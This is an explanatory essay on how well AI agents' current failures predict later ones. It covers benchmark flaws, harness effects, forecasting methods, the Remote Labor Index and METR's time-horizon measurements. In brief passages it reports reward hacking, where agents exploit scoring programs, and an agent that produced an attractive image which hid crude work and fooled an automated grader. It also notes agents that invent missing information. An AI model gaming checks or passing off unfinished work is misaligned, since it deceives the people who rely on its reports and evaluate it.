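# Whether AI agents' current failures predict their future failures, and how to plan for capability improvement

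## What does it mean for a failure to predict later failures?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Agents write software, search the web, fill in forms and, in a few experiments, run small businesses, but they often fail. Anyone who plans to rely on agents has to judge which of today's failures later agents will repeat, because the software and procedures around an agent can take months to build, and better models may arrive in the meantime.

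An experiment with a small shop shows why the judgement is hard. In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee questioned giving a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

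Claudius's losses that month could mean that agents cannot run a shop, or only that they cannot run one yet. Anthropic would not have hired Claudius but saw "clear paths to improvement" for most of its failures. But after Wall Street Journal reporters spent three weeks with a newer version, their article, which To Vima republished, called the agents a case study in "how inadequate and easily distracted this software can be". To decide between these conclusions, we also need to know why the shop lost money and whether that cause is about to change.

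### What a recorded failure belongs to

To make Claudius, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. Anthropic's engineers distinguish this from the evaluation harness, which hands out test tasks and grades the results. Claudius's harness included web search, control of the checkout prices and a way of keeping notes, since the shop's full history would not fit into the text that the model could process at once. Anthropic thought that many of the mistakes came from gaps in the harness. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, harness and computing budget.

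Most recorded failures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each result. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it passes. This rate can change with the model, the harness, the budget, the set of tasks or the date, though people quote it as if it described the model alone.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers, is an unusually clear example of failures that came mostly from the harness and the test rather than the model. In late 2025 its maintainers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, and it scored 78%. The maintainers next corrected several grading errors and dropped a task that needed a dataset no longer online, which brought the score to 95%, as they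 explain in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Of the 58 percentage points of failure first recorded, changing the harness removed 36 and repairing the test removed 17, leaving 5. The gain from changing the harness did not require a bigger budget. On the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, the run in Claude Code cost $87, while the runs that scored 42% cost more than $150. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in the maintainers' harness (42% against 51%), so a harness that suits one model can hold back another.

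A success rate also doesn't show how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each pass half of their attempts. One always passes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes them with a consistency score, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successes over many runs of a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. If the model stays the same, a failure by the first agent means it will fail that task again, while the second still has an even chance of passing on its next attempt.

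Consistency is one part of reliability, which is how steadily an agent succeeds when someone repeats a task or varies it slightly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds robustness, meaning how performance changes when a request is reworded or a tool breaks, and predictability, meaning whether an agent is right when it is confident. Measuring any of this takes repeated runs. In one office task from *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent passed in all 32 runs but did damage in four of them, so a single run would have missed the damage seven times out of eight. Even after eight runs without damage, the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate still reaches 37%.

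### Four causes of a recorded failure

When an agent fails a task, the model may lack the required ability, or the people who set it up may have elicited that ability badly. The user and the agent may also have misunderstood each other, or the task may be flawed or impossible. Only a failure caused by missing ability is direct evidence about the model, but a "fail" in a results table looks the same in all four cases.

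Flawed tasks are common enough to matter. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In 10.7% of the cases, the agent had completed the task but the automatic checker rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One broken task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that held no battery data. The error rate varied by benchmark, from none of 24 failures on one to more than a fifth on two others.

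Programming tests have similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in its first version. In one, two agents followed the instructions and returned the name "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample", which the instructions didn't specify. Limits on memory or disk space might also cause correct answers to fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 where the reference solution or the agents' attempts reached those limits.

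The CORE-Bench maintainers found that such defects were hardly noticeable when the best agents scored around 20%. The defects surfaced once agents became good enough to reach them, sometimes by using a valid method that nobody had foreseen. As agents improve, flawed tasks will therefore tend to make up a growing share of the remaining failures. This makes the last few failures on a nearly mastered benchmark poor evidence of a lasting limit unless someone has checked them by hand.

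Some corrections count against the agents. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they could not find undeserved successes. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of the checkers in six benchmarks, found that they erred in both directions but were more often too lenient than too strict. In the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the checkers for 36 of the 106 tasks audited gave full marks to a reference solution with one piece removed.

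*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a workable rule for deciding whether a failure is the agent's fault or the task's. The agent is at fault if it ignores a requirement that the instructions state clearly. If it would have had to guess what a hidden test required, the task is at fault, even if the agent's work was also wrong for other reasons. Running out of time counts against the agent if it chose a slow strategy, but not if the task could not be done in the time allowed.

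Failures caused by poor communication are harder to sort. Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list twelve problems, of which five concern what the agent must convey to the user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four affect both. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, draw on this work to argue that many failures blamed on the model are failures of interaction design. Claudius is a mild example, since its instructions said it was using email when its messages went through the chat service Slack. But a competent employee asks about unclear instructions, and an agent that doesn't ask arguably lacks an ability. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for missing information. It sorts more than 3,600 failed runs into categories, including one for agents that invent the information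 instead. Better instructions and better models would each prevent some of those failures.

A failure can be attributed to missing ability only after someone has ruled out the other causes, which few people do. Dong and colleagues count 122 of their 150 cases as genuine failures, meaning that the benchmark was not at fault. Most of these were failures of planning or of checking results. Some of the 122 may still have been caused by a harness that offered the model too few actions.

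The diagnosis also depends on where one looks for failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that 65.5% of the failures collected from GitHub concerned carrying out actions, compared with 17.4% of those in the research literature, which focuses on reasoning and learning. Developers may simply report the failures they hope to fix, but someone who knew agents only from research papers would probably still blame too much on weak reasoning.

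### Three ways to forecast

The no-change forecast is that later agents will perform the same as today's. It suits short periods. Over longer ones, it needs evidence that several generations of models, each with good elicitation, failed the same valid task at about the same rate, and one bad month in a shop is far from enough.

The trend forecast assumes that the past rate of improvement will continue. It requires a long, steady series of measurements on tasks similar to the one being forecast. The best-known series tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is expected to complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, of the evaluation group METR, describes about five years of exponential growth in the time horizon. No such series existed for shopkeeping in 2025, so any trend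 forecast for Claudius had to rely on trends from other kinds of work.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends that forecasters understand the process behind a trend. For those who cannot, it recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will go on for about as long as it already has. In the rule's simplest form, a trend of age *a* has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *x*) of lasting at least *x* more years. The essay dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so after seven years the era has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more, and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The essay does not apply the rule to failures, but the rule implies that a failure that has persisted through six years of new models should be expected to last longer than one first noticed last month.

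A causal forecast is based on what produces a failure and whether anyone is removing that cause. The best evidence for it comes from changing one thing at a time, as happened with CORE-Bench. Unlike a single trend line, it can predict that some failures will vanish while others stay. Anthropic made a rough forecast of this kind in its account of the shop. It traced many errors to poor tools and prompts, and suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too quick to grant favours.

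By the time Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* appeared in December 2025, the shop had newer models, a display of what each item had cost, and a procedure for checking prices before quoting them. It now rarely had a week at a loss, but the agents were still eager to please. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law forbids, until a member of staff stepped in. This fits the diagnosis well, but Anthropic had changed the model, the prompts and the tools together, and customers had grown tired of begging for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

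A defender of the no-change forecast could point to newer cases. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. At the end of November 2026, three leading models started fifteen real businesses for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and all fifteen lost money. But the conditions were harsh. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had to think up the businesses themselves, had no human help and could not approach strangers to find customers. Many human founders would also be losing money after 77 hours. Running a business involves too many different tasks for one forecast to cover them all.

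### The dispute over lasting limits

The best-known case against treating AI's current mistakes as permanent is "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", a September 2025 essay by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic. Schrittwieser compares the discussion of AI to the first weeks of Covid-19, when commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already implied one. He argues that people see an AI system make mistakes when it writes a program and decide that such systems will never reach human level, forgetting that a few years earlier an AI writing programs at all would have been science fiction. Others chat with two successive models, notice little difference, and conclude that progress has plateaued.

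Schrittwieser counters such impressions with measurements, METR's time horizons and an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations. He argues that a sudden stop would be very surprising after years of steady improvement. He predicts that agents will work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that a model will match human experts across many industries before the end of that year. Schrittwieser works for a company that sells these models, but his predictions are easy to check because they have dates.

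The argument is strong against anyone who concludes that AI agents will never do something because they can't do it today. It is weaker as a guide to whether a particular failure will last, because average performance can improve for years while one weakness remains. The comparison with Covid-19 is also awkward, because epidemiologists can estimate roughly when an epidemic will slow down as it runs out of people to infect, but nobody has an equally good estimate of where AI progress would stop.

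Those who believe in lasting limits say that certain failures show that the method lacks something. The researcher François Chollet designed puzzles, known as ARC, in which a solver sees about three examples of a grid changing by an unstated rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* explains that the puzzles impressed people because the answers seemed obvious to a human, yet models trained on trillions of words did badly. On this view, more training of the same sort adds knowledge but not the ability to deal with something new. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that the limit is in the data, because books and the internet already hold most of what humanity has learned and further recordings of human life would add little. Granger, writing for the OECD, makes the broader point that artificial neural networks have adopted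 surprisingly few of the properties of brains. Claudius returned to discount codes within days of renouncing them, which may likewise suggest that the model could not learn lastingly from a mistake. One can test whether better notes in the harness can make up for such a gap.

We can learn from a claim that names the mechanism behind a failure, even if the claim turns out to be wrong. A list of things machines currently can't do is much weaker evidence about later failures. In 2017, for example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was fair at the time, but agents have since far surpassed that level.

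A forecast that names a mechanism can still be wrong. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rightly objected to extending the time-horizon trend without asking what had driven it. The commenter thought the main drivers were running out and expected progress to level off by the end of 2025, barring a breakthrough in how models are built. But in March 2026, Cotra estimated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the newest Claude model had a time horizon of around twelve hours, with wide uncertainty, compared with about five hours for its predecessor, which was less than three months older.

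## What became of the failures that earlier agents showed?

Researchers have given later agents the tests that earlier agents failed, covering programming, office work, computer use and paid freelance projects. Later agents usually pass many of the tasks that earlier ones failed, often within a year or two. But harnesses, budgets and sometimes the tests themselves changed along with the models, so a rising score can overstate how fast the models improved.

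### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and input files and must deliver finished work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

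Three people compare each result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The professional's work sets the standard, so the human level is 100% by definition, though a second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short sometimes. The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful grading when nearly all the work fails, because graders who rejected everything without looking would agree every time.

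In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many of the agents' failures were elementary. Graders found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the deliveries and incomplete work in 35.7%, including videos that ran for seconds when the client had asked for minutes. The most common complaint was poor quality, at 45.6%.

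For some months afterwards, the no-change forecast did well. Gemini 3 Pro (1.25%) scored below Manus, GPT-5.2 (2.50%) only equalled it, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record only to 4.17%. That is ten projects, four more than Manus, and a lead that small could easily be luck. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, based on an unfinished run. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

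The largest jump came on 9 November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for two rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's failures fell from 234 projects to about 141 in a little over a year, and more than half of that fall came with a single model, which a straight line through the first few scores would not have predicted.

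### Four tests with other kinds of work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python programs. An agent receives the program's code and a description of the bug, and succeeds if its fix passes tests it has not seen. In OSWorld, an agent operates a desktop computer for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and a script checks the result. TheAgentCompany simulates a small software firm where the agent uses internal websites, writes code and messages simulated colleagues. Project Vend, the shop Claudius ran in Anthropic's office, has no success rate, so its profits serve as the measure.

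| Test | How success is judged | First score | Later score | Human level | Net share of first failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | People decide whether a client would accept the work | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 100% by definition | 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Hidden software tests | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | No measured rate | 71% |
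| OSWorld | Scripts check the result | 12.2% (best agent, April 2024) | 72.7% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, repaired edition) | 72.4% | 69% |
| TheAgentCompany | Checkpoints within each task; the score counts tasks completed in full | 24.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December 2024) | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | No measured rate | 8% |
| Project Vend | Profit or loss | Lost money (spring 2025) | Rarely a losing week (December 2025) | No measured rate | Not applicable |

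The last column divides the gain by the share of tasks that the first agent failed. For the Remote Labor Index, this is (41.3 − 2.5)/(100 − 2.5), or about 40%. This ratio makes tests with different starting points easier to compare, but it is a net figure, because a later agent may fail some tasks that an earlier one passed.

On OSWorld, agents went from a sixth of the human rate to about the human rate in less than two years. Anthropic's table lists a still higher score for November 2026, 89.3% for Fable 5.2. That score is from part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the test, so it doesn't continue the original series. The table omits SWE-bench Verified and instead includes FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, on which Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and 69.9%.

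Progress on TheAgentCompany was slow by comparison, with a gain of six percentage points. But the two models in the table came out within a year of each other, and both came out before 2026, so their scores are poor evidence of how today's agents would do in a simulated office.

AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work in Anthropic's November table, is a more recent case of slow improvement. Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the grading criteria, against 61.5% for Fable 5.1. In head-to-head comparisons it rated slightly below Opus 5.5, at 1785 points against 1800. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score. That test counts only work that a client would accept as a whole, while AA-Briefcase gives credit for each part of a task. Small improvements can make many nearly acceptable projects acceptable at once, so progress on the two tests may differ less than the scores do.

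Agents have also been slow to improve at running businesses. The office shop recovered, but that improvement did not carry over to the Stockholm café or the fifteen start-up businesses of 2026, which were harder assignments.

### Which failures disappeared fastest

Agents' failures disappeared fastest on tasks that a program can judge right or wrong within minutes, such as those in SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. Later agents eliminated about 70% of the first failures on each benchmark. A developer can have a model attempt such tasks many thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. This is harder to do for running a shop, where the consequences of a bad decision may take weeks to appear, or for making an advertisement that a client has to like.

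The Remote Labor Index partly breaks this pattern. Its projects need human graders, yet the best agents' failures fell by 40% in about thirteen months. In 2025 the successes were mostly audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. The Center for AI Safety's update describes clear improvement in visual work since then. Floor plans became more accurate, 3D models more detailed, and animations smoother and better matched to their soundtracks. But none of the three Fable 5 projects the update shows would have satisfied a client. One, a model of an engagement ring, looked convincing at first, but closer inspection revealed faults in the prongs holding the stone.

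The update gives examples but does not repeat the 2025 count of failure types, so it does not show whether corrupted files disappeared sooner than poor workmanship. It lists some tasks that a skilled person can do quickly but agents still could not do in mid-2026, such as transcribing music and playtesting a game in real time. Both require following sound or moving images closely.

Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing through a game. If they were right, better vision should have improved results, and Fable 5.2 fits that prediction. It scored 73.4% on Chartography, a test of reading charts, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1, and 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test of simulated robotics, up from 27.6%. But GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well, at 71.0%, and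 completed only half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2, so chart reading is at most one of the abilities that earlier agents lacked.

Better vision also explains some of the improvement in games. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate harness to play Pokémon, while Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. Better use of notes helped in *Slay the Spire*, where access to stored files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. These are the developer's own demonstrations and cover only two games, but they concern known weaknesses of earlier models, and Fable 5 had less help in Pokémon than those models did.

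### Hard tests invite improvement

Test designers want tests that current models fail, because a test that every model passes cannot separate good models from better ones. A low first score is therefore partly a product of the design. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of two exams for language models. On MMLU, a broad exam from 2020, the best score rose from 43.9% to 90.2% in 2025. In early 2025, MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, and others introduced a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% on it, although models had not become worse at exams that year. By April 2026, the best score on the new exam had reached 44.7%.

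Choosing tasks that models fail can also make scores rise when the models haven't improved. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the designers keep only those it gets wrong on one attempt. About 700 questions remain, and the model's recorded score on them is zero. If the same model tries again, it will answer about 210 of them correctly, for a score of 30%. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, so this effect probably caused some of the early rise in scores. It can hardly account for a rise to 44.7%, because it raises scores only on the first retest.

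The opposite problem appears near the top of the scale. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. Once the best models approach such a ceiling, the test is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates them. Developers then stop reporting it and move to a harder test, where the failure rate is high again. A planner's conclusions therefore depend on which tests they look at, because agents always fail a large share of current tests, while almost every failure on retired tests has been fixed.

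Benchmark designers also need tasks they can grade, and those are the easiest for developers to improve on. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares this to searching under a streetlight. Its example is GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic tasks from many occupations. Models mastered it soon after its release but did not take over the jobs to a corresponding degree. The Remote Labor Index is broader, but it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear, tutoring and other work with clients, and anything done in a team. An agent that completed all 240 projects might still be unable to manage a project itself.

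Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and reached much the same view. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that agents could take over a whole profession. Improvement on such tests does show that agents fail less often, but only at work where someone has already worked out what needs doing and written it down.

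### Training towards the test, and leaked answers

Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to train their models for it. A company could raise its score on the Remote Labor Index, without cheating or seeing any of the index's projects, by hiring designers to produce thousands of floor plans and 3D models and training on them. Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 for 3D design, hardware components, animations and videos with sound, which are close to the categories that make up the index. Such training would benefit a customer who wants floor plans. But anyone who expected the rise from 17.9% to 41.3% to be matched by equal progress in, say, negotiating with suppliers would be disappointed.

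Leakage is more damaging, because it can let a model pass without the ability that the test is meant to measure. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, and their fixes are public too, so a model trained on public code may have seen the answers. OpenAI, which had released the test in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after its researchers found that leading models could reproduce the original human fix for some of the tasks. They also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and found faults in the tests or descriptions of more than half. Because leaked answers raised scores and faulty tasks lowered them, the last few points on SWE-bench Verified are nearly meaningless as a measure of ability.

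One remedy is to test agents on material they cannot have seen. SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that Scale AI introduced in 2025, drew some tasks from public code and others from code obtained privately from start-ups. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%, respectively. The private code may have been harder, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Even if leakage did explain all of it, most of the measured ability would remain.

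The Remote Labor Index provides stronger evidence that agents have really overcome earlier failures. Its makers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, and none of the project descriptions appear in web searches. Some of the human results are online, though not as complete deliveries, and the makers block the agents from those websites. Under those conditions the best score still rose more than sixteenfold. The protection is imperfect, because testing a commercial model on a private project normally means sending the brief to the model's developer, who could train on it. But an agent that had memorised a brief would still have to produce a floor plan or a film that a client would accept.

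Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the group expects of an employee. This is consistent with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects, because an agent can do a good deal of acceptable work and still fall short of what an employer wants from a colleague. The result suggests that planners would learn more from testing agents on twenty tasks from their own organisation's files than from another public leaderboard score. But without earlier runs of the same tasks, Hong's result cannot show how fast the shortfall is shrinking.

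### Changes in harness, budget and grading

The choice of harness affected scores on the Remote Labor Index from the start. In 2025 GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects when it used only typed commands and 0.8% when it also operated a screen. Brand and Burnham suspected the early runs had not shown the models' best performance.

The runs of July 2026 took place under far better conditions. The Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's programming harness, Claude Code or Codex, and added the ability to operate a screen. Agents had more than thirty professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which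 costs more to use.

Some of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% must have come from these changes, but nobody can say how much without running an older model under the new conditions. When Carlini moved Opus 4.5 to a different harness on CORE-Bench, its score rose by 36 points, so the effect can be large, but it also varies. GPT-5.5 had the same kind of help as Fable 5 and reached only 6.3%. The general improvement in conditions cannot explain this large difference, though the bigger budget might explain part of it.

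The models therefore improved more slowly than the series of scores implies, and the earlier agents were more capable than they seemed. Someone who had built a better harness in 2025 could have removed some of the failures without waiting for a new model.

Larger budgets also make each success more expensive. If every project used the full $150 allowed, a success rate of 15.8% would bring the cost of each acceptable result to about $950, because the customer also pays for the failures. The professionals charged $633 on average. Most projects used less than $150, so the actual cost was lower, but it doesn't include the wages of whoever has to sort the good deliveries from the bad.

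Reports can differ in which answers they count as the model's own. Safeguards in Fable 5 block some requests, and under some settings the weaker Opus 4.8 then answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of its tasks. Some evaluators counted Opus 4.8's answers and others tried to measure Fable 5 alone, so their scores are hard to compare. Developers can also choose how much reasoning effort to allow, and more effort does not always improve results. According to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at high effort, not maximum effort. Trying several settings and publishing the best result would raise a score slightly through luck alone.

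Changing the grader can distort results even more. Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do it and adjusted its strictness until it agreed with people about four earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of projects between them. The agent was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.33%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a grader could notice only by opening the 3D file.

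The automatic grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it was useful for comparing agents. But if the grading had switched from humans to this grader over time, failures would have seemed to disappear two or three times as fast as they really did. A company that lets one agent approve another's work can get the same false impression. As agents get better at producing work that looks finished, their remaining failures become harder to see, which may explain part of any drop in reported failures.

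## How is the trend in agent task completion measured?

METR's time horizon rates each agent by the length of task it can handle. This avoids the problem of saturated tests, so agents from 2019 and 2026 can appear on the same chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since changed both the tasks and the statistics.

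### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are very short software steps, 157 come from a collection of longer problems called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

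To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one slow attempt from counting too much. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable times for a task, it relies on an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

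To test an agent, METR staff choose a harness and fix obvious problems using a small, separate set of tasks. They then run the agent about six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. They also check for reward hacking, where an agent earns marks by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores where they find it.

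The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. METR fits *h* and β separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β). METR gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

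GPT-5 makes a convenient example. METR's first estimate of its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdko, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, recorded an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. For *p* to equal 0.8, the expression β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. The two horizons, 137 and 25 minutes, are 2.454 doublings apart, so β is 1.386/2.454, or about 0.56. From these two numbers one can work out the prediction for any other length. GPT-5 should succeed at 97% of two-minute tasks, 26% of eight-hour tasks and 9% of tasks that take a 40-hour week. (Some of METR's notes write the curve with natural logarithms, which makes β about 0.81 for GPT-5 but leaves the predictions unchanged.)

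To estimate a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. It then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line through those of the frontier models. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which is how long the best agents' horizon takes to double.

### Three rounds of results

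| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | Longest 50% horizon mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | 170 | About 7 months, since 2019 | Around 110 minutes (o3) |
| Revision of January 2026 | 228 | About 4.3 months, since 2023 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Update of November 2026 | Suite extended with much longer tasks | About 3.6 months | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |

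Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to AI systems becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. They calculated that if the trend continued and held for real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

For the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. It also moved to a different system for running the tests, which made little difference. On the enlarged suite, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes under the old system and 119 under the new one.

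The new tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models made the trend line steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

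The choice of starting year has an even larger effect. In the January data, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows by factors of 3.6, 7 and 17 a year.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore not broken, although the same models fell short of people on tasks that call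 for judgement.

The fall in doubling time from 4.3 to 3.6 months is within the uncertainty of the January estimate, so it does not show that growth accelerated. The January estimate was 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 3.6 months is about 110 days. The new figure is also longer than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for the period since 2024. The evidence for faster growth is the difference between the years before and after about 2024.

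### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. In a single long task, such as debugging a complicated system, each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

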